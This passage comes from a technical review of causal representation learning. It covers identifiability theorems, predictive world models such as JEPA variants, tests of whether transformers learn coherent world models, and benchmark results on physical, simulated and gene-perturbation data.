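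BISCUIT therefore requires much less annotation than CITRIS, but it assumes that a command affects the variables only through the switches. Under this assumption, a gentle shove and a hard one would have the same distribution of effects, which is false for the gliding block. CITRIS itself recovered variables well in rendered videos but failed on the physical system in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

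Mechanisms can also change gradually, as when polish wears off the table. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) treats every intermediate condition as a weighted mixture of a few pure ones. The learner trains on labelled recordings of the pure conditions, here a freshly polished table and a worn one. It learns one encoder for all of them and a separate dynamics model for each. Given a new, unlabelled recording, it estimates the weights at each moment by least squares.

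Fan and colleagues prove that the variables are identifiable up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each one, and they bound the error in the weights. If the camera takes eight times as many frames while the polish wears off over the same period, the bound on the squared error falls to about a quarter of its previous value, apart from an approximation error that extra frames do not reduce.

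### Structure in place of extra data

A preference for simple mechanisms can sometimes replace labels and interventions. Moran and Aragam cite a 2022 theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues which identifies latent variables up to order and separate rescaling if few arrows connect them from one time step to the next. The objective rewards a good fit to the data and penalises arrows. Suppose the block's position and the lamp's brightness follow

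Z1(t+1) = 0.9·Z1(t) + noise

Z2(t+1) = 0.5·Z2(t) + noise

where the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Each variable depends only on its own past, so there are two arrows. The variables W1 and W2, rotated by 45 degrees, follow

W1(t+1) = 0.7·W1(t) − 0.2·W2(t) + noise

W2(t+1) = −0.2·W1(t) + 0.7·W2(t) + noise

and their noise terms are also independent and standard normal. Both models fit the recording equally well, but the second has four arrows, so the learner rejects it. If both variables had the coefficient 0.9, the rotated model would also have two arrows and the learner could not choose.

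The choice depends on the assumption being true. If W1 and W2 were the separate objects and influenced each other, the recording would look the same, and the learner would still return Z1 and Z2.

Restrictions on how latent variables affect the observations can make the latent variables recoverable even without a time series. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, assume that each latent variable is either 0 or 1 and that each observed variable depends on only a few latent variables. In an educational test, for example, the latent variables are the skills a pupil may or may not have mastered, and each question draws on some of them. Given the skills, the answers are independent of one another.

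Zhang and colleagues prove that data from a single environment are enough to identify the latent distribution, the links between skills and questions, and the causal graph among the skills. Except on a set of parameter values with measure zero, only the order of the latent variables remains ambiguous. Because a continuous latent variable can be stretched, a cutoff between "mastered" and "not mastered" has no fixed meaning. A binary variable avoids this problem because it has no scale.

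The method fits the model by penalised maximum likelihood, samples artificial pupils from it, then runs a standard causal discovery algorithm on their skills. This last step is guaranteed to recover the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown. The approach suits tests and medical symptoms better than it suits the table, where positions are continuous and any pixel may show either block.

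Hidden discrete structure can also help recover continuous variables. According to Moran and Aragam, if the latent variables form distinct, normally distributed clusters and the mixing is piecewise linear, a learner can recover them without labels, up to order, scale and a shift.

Models of scenes composed of objects use another restriction. They describe a picture with several slots, one per object, and reconstruct the picture from the slots. According to Kori and Russo's summary, the theorems in this area guarantee that whole objects are recovered up to the order of the slots, and each object's attributes up to an affine map. The red block's slot might therefore contain the sum and the difference of its position and its brightness. It would contain nothing about the blue block, but a planner could not change the red block's position alone by changing one coordinate. Reordering the slots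 is harmless as long as the model reorders their actions in the same way.

This restriction requires objects to occupy separate parts of the picture. When Brehmer and colleagues tried a slot-based model on their images of a robot arm and lights, it scored only 0.38 for disentanglement. They attribute the failure to the lights, which are not confined to one part of the picture.

### A shared principle that need not be causal

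Yao, Rancati and colleagues argue that many of these methods work the same way. The learner is given groups of observations that share some property, and it looks for coordinates that preserve this property without losing information. For two cameras, the property is the exact value of the shared variables. For two datasets that differ by an intervention on the blue block, it is the distribution of the red block's position. Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing identifiability results, from work on multiple views, interventions, time series and multiple tasks, are special cases of their theorem.

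The theorem doesn't require the common property to have a causal origin. To test this, Yao and colleagues invented the "nintervention", which replaces a variable's distribution and cuts the variable off from both its causes and its effects. In the chain from toxin exposure to disease to symptoms, a nintervention would give each patient a new, random severity of disease while the symptoms continued to reflect the old one, which no treatment could do. The distributions of exposure and symptoms would still stay the same, and they use simulated data to argue that existing interventional methods need only this invariance to identify the variables.

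This helps anyone who wants to apply the methods, because data can be useful without containing genuine interventions. Yao and colleagues improved estimates of a treatment's effect on ants by requiring only that a classifier's error be similar across videos. But it also weakens the inference from "this method provably recovered the variable" to "this variable is causal". Suppose a robot always carries the two blocks together on a tray, and the learner gets pictures from before and after each trip. The gap B − R is the same in both pictures, so the learner can recover it up to rescaling. The gap is a real feature of the scene, but in the causal model it is just the glide plus 5 centimetres. Someone who wants to widen it still has to decide which block to move, and the two choices have different effects.

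The learner needs causal assumptions when it has to recover the graph, which Yao and colleagues consider essential for generalising to interventions that are not in the data. With three cameras, it can isolate the red block, the blue block and the lamp without learning whether the red block pushes the blue one. With minor exceptions, the learner must also know in advance which observations belong together. In the tabletop examples, that knowledge comes from whoever installed the cameras, kept the log or decided what counts as the same scene.

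## Whether models trained only to predict recover the same variables

Consecutive video frames show the same scene a moment apart, so a network that learns to predict one frame from another gets paired observations without anyone having to match them. If prediction alone were enough to recover the true variables, emergent world models would achieve the goal of causal representation learning without special datasets or objectives. Several papers from 2026 work out when prediction is enough for one popular family of predictive models.

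### Predicting codes instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts codes instead of pixels. An encoder turns each of two related observations, such as consecutive frames, into a code, a short list of numbers. Training either makes the two codes similar or teaches a second network, the predictor, to compute the later code from the earlier one. No decoder reconstructs the image, so the encoder can ignore details such as the grain of a wooden block.

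The objective has a trivial solution, known as collapse, in which the encoder gives every picture the same code. The prediction is then perfect, but the code is useless. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a standard normal distribution, in which every coordinate has variance 1 and is independent of the others. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constraint in a world model that also receives the robot's actions. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on raw pixels in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Simple probes can read physical quantities from its codes.

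Without such a constraint, accurate prediction barely restricts the coordinates a model uses. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that one can replace the code of a perfectly predicting plain JEPA with any invertible linear mixture of it, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. A code that contains R + B and R − B therefore predicts as well as one that contains the two block positions, R and B.

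### How prediction penalises nonlinear codes

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that the normal constraint rules out much more than collapse. They assume a world with N independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. Between one view of the scene and the next, every variable changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns the variables into observations. The code has N coordinates, and training minimises the average squared distance between the codes of the two views.

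Because every code coordinate has variance 1, minimising this distance is the same as maximising the correlation of each coordinate between the views. Any coordinate, viewed as a function of the true variables, splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and these parts are uncorrelated with one another. Between views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of

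0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882,

while a purely linear one reaches 0.9. Every bit of nonlinearity lowers the score, so the best code is linear. The normal constraint also requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the only linear maps that preserve this are rotations and reflections. An optimal code is therefore the true state, rotated or reflected, and it follows the true dynamics as well. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, given some standard background results.

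Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for a wider class of worlds, in which the variables are still independent and evolve with additive noise but can have other distributions. If every optimal code with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates is a linear function of the variables in such a world, the variables must be normal. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable still increases or decreases monotonically with it, but not linearly. In linear independent component analysis, by contrast, normal variables are the ones that cannot be separated. Here normality makes the recovery linear, although the variables are still recovered only up to a rotation.

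Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a further theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the distance between the covariance matrix of the codes and the identity matrix. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation or reflection of the true state differs from the code by a mean squared error of at most

D + (ε + D)².

For the coordinate that was 20% quadratic, δ is 2 × (0.9 − 0.882) = 0.036, so D is 0.2. If ε is zero, the bound is 0.24, and the actual error is about 0.21.

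However, the theorem assumes that each variable depends only on its own past. It therefore excludes effects of one variable on another, which are important for causal modelling, such as a red block pushing a blue one.

### Tests inside and outside the assumptions

In simulations that met the assumptions, the codes explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true variables when there were up to 2,048 of them. With 4,096 variables the figure fell to 66%, but larger training batches restored it to 99.9%. One of the smaller simulations twisted two normally distributed variables into a spiral that was also normally distributed. An encoder could have produced normally distributed codes by leaving these observations unchanged, so to identify the variables it must also be trained to give paired views similar codes.

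The assumptions mattered a good deal when Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on pictures of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles were drawn from the assumed normal process, the codes linearly explained up to 95% of the variance of the angles. When a controller moved the arm in pursuit of goals, the angles explained at most half of the variance of the codes, whatever the spacing between frames. At the best spacing, the codes still explained about 80% of the variance of each angle, so they contained much of the information in a distorted form. Klindt and colleagues recommend data from exploration that resembles a random walk, but robots at work don't usually move that way.

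Some other departures did little harm. Adding a predictor to the model barely changed recovery (0.987 or 0.988, compared with 0.989). When the code had fewer coordinates than the world had variables, it recovered as many dimensions well as it had coordinates, and the rest poorly. Photographs have no true variables to compare with, so the test was whether a linear classifier could read nine annotated factors from the code. LeJEPA scored 67.7%, DINO, another self-supervised method with the same training data, scored 58.9%, and raw pixels scored 55.5%. LeJEPA's score is still far from the near-perfect recovery in the simulations.

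### What a rotation leaves undetermined

A rotation is harmless for some kinds of planning. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotating the state does not change the costs, a planner that uses the learned code finds the same best plan, at the same cost, as one that uses the true variables. Their example is a planner that tries to reach a goal by shortening the distance between the current code and the code of a goal picture. In the experiment with the arm, straight lines through the code of the normally trained encoder gave paths about as short as those planned with the true joint angles. The encoder trained on the controller's recordings gave longer paths.

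Many instructions don't have this symmetry. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If each coordinate mixes the positions of both, changing a single coordinate can't move only the cup. The distance to a goal picture doesn't help either if the user cares about the cup but not the lighting, because it includes every variable. It also measures each variable in units of its usual variation, so a variable that hardly varied during training gets a large weight, whether or not it matters to the user.

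With labels, the rotation is easy to remove. If the code is exactly a rotation of N variables, N suitable pictures labeled with a variable's value are enough to calculate which direction in the code represents that variable. But somebody has to name the variable and measure it first.

Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation without labels or actions by looking at which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose a picture has 4,096 pixels, a block can move anywhere on a table that fills the lower half, and a lamp lights the whole scene. The block's position affects 2,048 pixels and the lamp's brightness affects all 4,096, which makes 6,144 links between variables and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate mixes the two variables and affects every pixel, which makes 8,192 links. Their method, DSReg, estimates locally how the observations depend on a trained encoder's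 code, then searches for the rotation that makes this dependence sparsest. They prove that the rotation with the fewest links recovers each variable up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and their effects don't cancel.

In tests with encoders trained from pixels, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When the experimenters gave two variables the same set of affected quantities, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate the two variables, as the theory predicts. Such pairs don't seem unusual, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not produce them. For example, two wooden blocks of different sizes that can both reach every part of a table affect the same pixels. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

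### Actions that change the mechanisms

A robot's own actions can also remove the rotation. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, assume that each variable depends on some of the variables at the previous step, on the action and on independent noise. Unlike Klindt and colleagues, they allow variables to affect each other. They prove that a JEPA-style learner recovers every variable up to order and separate rescaling if actions alter the mechanisms in enough different ways. For d variables this takes 2d + 1 actions, or 21 for ten variables. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem on recorded labels gives the same number for normal variables with changing means and variances.

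The number of actions required comes from two quantities per variable, the slope and the curvature of the log density of its next value. With d variables, each action gives a list of 2d quantities. The theorem requires that the differences between 2d of these lists and a reference list be linearly independent. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the curvature is −1/σ², so it changes only if the action changes the amount of noise. Actions that only move objects to different places, with the same uncertainty, therefore fail the condition, however many there are. A robot meets the condition more easily if some of its shoves have less predictable results than others.

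The learner must also use the actions in the right way. A-JEPA, the method of Liu and colleagues, predicts a separate mean and variance for each code coordinate and treats the coordinates as independent given the previous state and the action. A rotated code usually violates this independence when an action changes the noise of only one variable. The training objective rewards accurate predictions of this form and discourages codes that discard information.

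In simulations with five variables, the MCC rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven, so recovery apparently degrades gradually when there are fewer actions than that. Each action stayed fixed for a whole episode of 2,000 samples, so it was much like an environment in the earlier theorems. Recovery was worse when actions could change only the means or only the variances, and the MCC fell to 0.53 when the experimenters removed so many observed coordinates that the observations no longer determined the state. Finding the causal graph was harder than finding the variables. The best F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, was about 0.70.

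Liu and colleagues then compared A-JEPA with LeWorldModel and a similar method, PLDM, in four simulated control tasks with camera images. A-JEPA had the highest MCC in all four, although the other methods received the same actions. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from PLDM's code with an R-squared of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. In runs with a fixed code size, A-JEPA's MCC was 0.93 for an arm with two joints and 0.87 for the cube, but 0.62 for a task where a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Liu and colleagues chose that size partly by MCC, which a user without the true state could not compute.

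The most practical result concerns transfer. Liu and colleagues trained all three methods on videos of three types of robot and tested them, without further training, on two others. Each model predicted its own codes up to 20 steps ahead:

| R-squared after 20 steps | A-JEPA | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka robot | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.7 |
| Sawyer robot | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.3 |

This is a large difference on real footage, and it fits the idea that separate mechanisms carry over to new conditions. But each model is scored on its own codes, so the test does not establish that A-JEPA found these robots' true variables. A-JEPA also differs from the other models in several ways. Liu and colleagues warn that recovering separate variables does not by itself guarantee better long-range predictions.

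The design of A-JEPA matters as much as its scores for judging whether prediction is enough, because the model adds the usual elements of causal representation learning to a predictive architecture. It assumes independent mechanisms, models each variable separately and requires data in which the mechanisms change.

### Predicting the effects of actions not taken

A model used for planning must also predict what would happen under actions the robot did not take. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies this for systems with normally distributed variables and linear dynamics. Under two conditions, the learner recovers the effects of actions, and it recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection.

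One condition is that the state variables do not differ too much in predictability. Suppose the current state and action account for 90% of the variance of a block's next position but only 50% of the variance of a lamp's next brightness. A quadratic function of the block's position can then be up to 81% predictable, so a learner may gain more from encoding the block twice than from encoding the lamp. The proof requires the predictability of the least predictable direction to exceed the square of that of the most predictable one. This example does not meet the requirement because 0.5 is less than 0.81. The requirement is sufficient but apparently not necessary, since errors in the experiments changed smoothly as the systems crossed this boundary.

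The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose a block's next position is z′ = 0.9z + 0.8a + noise, where z is its current position and a is the robot's command. If the robot always chooses a = −0.5z, the data satisfy z′ = 0.5z + noise. A model in which commands have no effect fits these data perfectly, but it is useless for choosing a different command.

A little random exploration makes the effect of actions identifiable in principle, but the estimate may be poor. If the random part of the commands has standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues construct predictors whose error under freely varied commands is 1/σ² times their error on the training behaviour. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 becomes 1. In their simulations, a model trained without exploration was accurate for the robot's usual actions but badly wrong for others, so the planner chose action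 sequences that ended far from where the model predicted. More exploration nearly eliminated these planning errors. A low prediction error on recorded behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what actions do.

### Coordinates for a frozen video model

Researchers can also learn better coordinates for a video generator without changing the generator itself. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates video by gradually removing noise, and then froze it. They trained a small network to extract coordinates from the model's internal representation of each frame, using temporal or other recorded information, as in time-contrastive learning. If the frozen representation preserves the state and the earlier theorems' conditions hold, those theorems guarantee that the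 new coordinates match the true variables one to one.

In practice, the coordinates contained almost all the information about the state but did not separate the variables well:

| Simulated system | Frozen diffusion model with time-contrastive learning: R-squared / MCC | iVAE: R-squared / MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 0.998 / 0.694 | 0.998 / 0.714 |
| Robot manipulation | 1.000 / 0.679 | 1.000 / 0.678 |
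| Walking robot | 1.000 / 0.628 | 1.000 / 0.626 |

The scores are almost the same as iVAE's, so the diffusion model brought no clear gain in separating the variables. Sandilya and colleagues don't claim such a gain, and aim instead to give an existing generator usable coordinates without retraining it.

They recovered the causal graph of the falling objects without error, even though the MCC was only about 0.7. However, to do this they aligned the learned coordinates with the known state variables and told the method how many causes each variable has, and a user who starts from unlabelled video has neither piece of information. For the walking robot, the learned dynamics correctly predicted the direction of its response to a command to move backwards, but underestimated the size.

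### What large predictive networks seem to learn

Most large networks are trained without a normal constraint or a separate model for each variable. High accuracy on ordinary data also falls short of the robustness that the theorems on robust agents require.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The transformer predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R-squared above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the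 correct law every time.

The data may partly explain this failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the trajectories contain little information about a quantity in the law. The comparison model was given the mass. Still, a network that had learned the law should at least have been wrong in the same way in every sample. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture.

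The objection about missing information doesn't apply to the board game Othello, where the sequence of moves determines the board exactly. A 2024 paper by Vafa and others compared the outputs of fixed models with known world models, while the 2025 paper examines how a trained network learns something new. The experimenters assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and looked at its predictions for other games. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and usually different answers across the experiments for games that lead to different boards.

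The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. The same network without earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board, although about 90% of its top predictions were legal moves. It tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. Another type of network, trained to output the whole board, often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This is understandable because predicting a legal move requires only enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

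These results are compatible with the Othello experiments of 2022, although the two seem to conflict. Reading the board from a network's activity with a probe shows that the information is present, and changing the predictions by altering that activity shows that the network uses the information to predict moves. Neither shows that the network will rely on the information in a new task. As Vafa and colleagues point out, probes may be able to read several descriptions of the state from the same activity, and a probe alone can't determine which one the network uses.

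*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives more reason to doubt probes. It describes a search for sequences of legal moves that would lead a game-playing model to make an illegal one. The search succeeded with every training setup, even for models trained on a large set of high-quality games, which had otherwise looked sound. Probes for the state of the board helped little in any form and seemed mostly unrelated to the moves the models generated. Studying a network's mechanisms directly might settle which variables it uses, but at least one interpretability team has moved to more pragmatic work based on tasks it can test on today's models, as its talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains.

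Each network in these experiments learned from only one kind of sequence, and the orbit model has only 109 million parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are trained on far more varied data, which more strongly favors learning variables that are useful across tasks. The experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly and still have an incoherent world model, but they don't show that this always happens.

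It would be more encouraging if different networks arrived at the same internal structure. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors in five simulated environments, using the same predictor architecture on top of different frozen image encoders. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same situations close together. Predictors built on transformer encoders generally grew more alike during training, while one built on a convolutional encoder, an older type of image network, stayed different. The convolutional version also planned worst in four of the five environments.

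This agreement is evidence that prediction shapes internal structure, but the measure compares which inputs each model represents close together, and rotating a representation does not change that. Two models could therefore get a perfect score and still mix every variable with every other. They could also make the same mistake, such as grouping together all the boards that allow the same next moves.

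## How the methods perform on physical, simulated and biological data

The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they don't show whether a method finds the right variables in a finite set of real images. Most published experiments don't show this either, because researchers usually generate test data that fit their own method's assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical apparatus whose causal variables they could set and record.

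### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with a light source at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames before it reaches a camera. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the latent variables, and the optics and the camera are the mixing function. Sensors also measure the electric current, the filter angles and the light at three points.

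The tunnel's optics are simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers scale the light by about the squared cosine of the angle between them, so at 60 degrees they let through a quarter of the light they pass when aligned. Turning both by the same amount does not change the brightness, but reflections off their frames form a halo that reveals each angle. Different inputs so produce different pictures, as most of the theorems require. Unlike a typical rendered scene, the tunnel also produces noise, because the lamps flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensor readings contain errors.

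For the first test, the computer drew the inputs from a linear causal model with normally distributed noise. Gamella and colleagues took 60,000 pictures, 10,000 without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions that shifted the mean of one input. As a control, they built a simulator that produces noise-free pictures and sensor readings from the same inputs, and repeated the tests on its output.

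They tested the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which compares datasets from different interventions, a multiview method, which looks for what several views share, and CITRIS, which uses a log of interventions over time. The table gives the scores for the contrastive method and CITRIS:

| Method and score | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC (best is 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
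| Contrastive: errors in the graph (best is 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R-squared for the matching input (best is 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R-squared for a wrong input (best is near 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

On the real pictures, the contrastive method's variables had little relation to the inputs, and five runs with different random seeds produced very different graphs. On the synthetic pictures, it recovered the variables fairly well and got only one arrow wrong, which counts as two errors. The experimenters improved this graph score by using the true graph to decide how many arrows to keep. In early trials, the method also failed when the causal model's noise terms did not have mean zero, which users cannot check without seeing the latent variables.

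The multiview method received the same 60,000 samples, divided into four views: the picture, a set of current and light readings, and one angle reading for each polariser. The picture and the light readings both depend on the three colours. Different colours can give similar light readings, which violates an assumption of the theory, but the method still recovered the colours. With one typical choice of training settings, R-squared was 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue.

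The picture and an angle reading share only that angle. With the same settings, R-squared was only about 0.38 for each polariser, although this case looks easier because the reading is almost a copy of the true angle. The encoder for the readings learned the angle correctly, but the encoder for the pictures did not. The results on synthetic data were no better overall.

CITRIS used a separate recording of 100,000 time steps. Red and the first polariser moved at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. In 70% of the steps, the computer also set one input to a random value and logged which one. Each group of coordinates that CITRIS learns should predict its own input well and the others poorly, but the scores were almost the reverse. Doubling the training time and fixing the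 assignment of coordinates to inputs did not help.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

Such a method can fail either because the data violate its assumptions (misspecification) or because training does not reach the solution that the theorem describes (optimisation failure). Fixing misspecification requires different data or a more general theorem, while fixing an optimisation failure requires better engineering. Gamella and colleagues matched the causal models and interventions to each method's assumptions, so that only the real mixing process could violate them.

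The contrastive method's failure looks like misspecification, since it recovered the variables once the simulator replaced the real optics. The experimenters suggest that noise makes the interventions the method relies on harder to detect. This is plausible, but the synthetic images also lack some fine reflections around the polarisers, so noise is not the only difference between the real and synthetic images.

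Noise cannot be the main problem for the other two methods, because they did about as badly without it. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of misspecification and optimisation failure, and can't rule out that another architecture or more data would help. Careless use is unlikely to explain the results, because the team searched over training settings, first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper, and had help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods.

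The pictures certainly contain the information needed to recover the inputs. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled pictures predicted the five inputs for new pictures with an R-squared of 0.976. The multiview method's own picture encoder, when trained with labels, recovered the two angles with an R-squared of 0.993. Learning with labels is much easier, so these scores are not a fair target for unsupervised methods, but they rule out the camera and the encoder's capacity as explanations for those methods' lower scores.

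The tunnel tests only assumptions about the mixing function. A computer generated the causal relations between the inputs, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether causal relations in nature have the form that the theorems require. A method that succeeded in the tunnel could still fail elsewhere. The choice of methods was also biased towards those with available code.

The published paper includes corrections made after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-developed the multiview method, and his colleagues. The corrections clarify that different inputs do give different pictures and fix an incorrect statement about the R-squared score used for the multiview method. The correction notice lists no change to the results.

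*CIDER-FM* (2026), a foundation model for causal inference, uses the dataset for a different task, predicting how the red lamp affects a light sensor behind the polarisers. The model receives the lamp settings as named columns, so it does not have to find variables in images.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator can provide far more varied scenes than one apparatus, and the true variables are still known. *CausalVerse* contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes. The scenes show people in rooms, physical processes such as a cylinder compressing a spring, robots at work, and road traffic. The number of causal variables ranges from 3 to more than 100. Users can change the simulation so that it meets or violates a particular assumption.

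The main test did not adapt the data to any method. On three scenes of physical processes, the average scores were:

| Method | MCC | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (prefers few arrows) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

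Three of the four unsupervised methods kept most of the information about the variables but did not separate them. The contrastive and multiview methods are designed to recover only blocks of variables, so this is not really a failure for them. The sufficient-change method is designed to separate single variables, but it needs 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables, and these scenes had only four. On a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved.

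Correct environment labels matter too. On pictures of people in rooms, the sufficient-change method had an R-squared of −6.8 when the room labels were wrong, much worse than guessing the average every time. Results were also poor on videos of falling objects and of robots, where none of five time-series methods had an MCC above about 0.25.

The training objective also matters. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li and colleagues compared several objectives on CausalVerse under the same causal constraints. A contrastive objective had an MCC of 0.36 in one setting and 0.62 in another, compared with 0.16 and 0.48 for a clustering objective. The contrastive objective's R-squared was above 0.9 in both settings, so here too most of the information was present but mixed.

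Results are much better when the experimenter can intervene on every variable as the theorems require. In *ROPES*, Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the joint angles of a simulated robot arm from greyscale pictures. They moved one joint at a time and drew its angle from two different distributions, which gives the two perfect interventions per variable that the general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires. The pictures are labelled by intervention, but the method isn't given the angles.

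With one camera and the three joints that move in its plane, the correlation with the true angle was at least 0.94 for each joint. With two cameras and all six joints, accuracy was uneven, with a typical error of about 7 degrees for the second joint but 27 degrees for the third. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to interventions that were harder to tell apart in the pictures. A competing method trained on about 13,000 labelled samples was similarly accurate on four of the six joints. With labels for the whole dataset, its errors were 2 to 6 degrees.

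In a further test, some joint angles influenced others, which the theory allows. The errors fell for five of the six joints, including the sixth. But the sixth joint's correlation with the true angle also fell, from 0.88 to 0.76, so its smaller error probably reflects a narrower range of movement.

This is strong evidence that the theory can work on complex images. But only the joint angles varied, while the lighting, background and cameras stayed fixed. Converting the learned coordinates into degrees also required 1,000 labelled samples. Neither the robot arm data nor CausalVerse has the sensor noise of a real camera, and that noise may be why the contrastive method failed in the light tunnel.

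### Gene perturbations

Biological data include many real interventions. In Perturb-seq experiments, researchers use CRISPR gene editing to switch individual genes on or off in many cells, then measure the activity of all genes in each cell. Each perturbation provides a separate dataset, as in the theorems on interventions. But sequencing destroys the cell, so methods that need measurements of the same system before and after an intervention do not apply.

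Uhler and Zhang (2025), in *Causal Structure and Representation Learning with Biomedical Applications*, interpret the latent variables as gene programs, groups of genes that act together. Their theorem covers soft interventions with unknown targets and any invertible polynomial mixing function. It assumes that each perturbation directly changes one program and that at least one perturbation targets each program. Under these assumptions, the data determine which perturbations act on the same program and which programs are upstream of others. Under a further condition, they also determine which programs directly affect which others. However, the values recovered for each cell may still be mixtures of several programs' values.

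This partial result avoids a problem with learning from pictures, where someone must work out what each coordinate means. Researchers can label each gene program because they know which genes they perturbed. But the method's assumptions are demanding. Uhler and Zhang applied it to an experiment by Norman and others with 8,907 unperturbed and 99,590 perturbed cells, in which each perturbation activated one or two of 105 genes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so some programs may well have had no perturbation of their own, and one gene may affect several programs directly.

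Nobody knows the true programs, so researchers have to validate the results indirectly:

- They can predict the effects of combined perturbations that were not in the training data, as Uhler and Zhang did with the Norman data.
- They can learn a graph from unperturbed cells and check it against perturbed ones. An earlier study of this kind learned graphs for 24 genes from 992 unperturbed cells and tested them on 13,534 cells with one of eight genes deleted.
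- They can use a simulator of gene regulation, where the true graph is known.

The second and third approaches have mostly been used for methods that treat the measured genes as the causal variables. The first is the main quantitative test for latent programs, but it is weak evidence because a model can predict combinations of familiar interventions perfectly and still have the wrong variables, as in the linear example with two sensors.

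This kind of prediction often needs no learned representation. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with very simple formulas. Five of the models were foundation models, trained in advance on large collections of cells. On the Norman data, the models learned from all 100 single perturbations and half of the 124 double ones, then predicted the effects of the other half.

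The simple alternative adds the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating one gene raises the logarithm of another gene's activity by 1, and activating a second raises it by 0.5, the predicted increase from activating both is 1.5. This formula had a substantially lower error than all seven models, although it used no data from the double perturbations.

Addition works well partly because real interactions are uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a double perturbation and a measured gene, about 4%. None of the deep models found these interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from unperturbed cells, although this is where they should have had an advantage. For perturbations of genes that were not in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a linear model or the average over all training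 perturbations.

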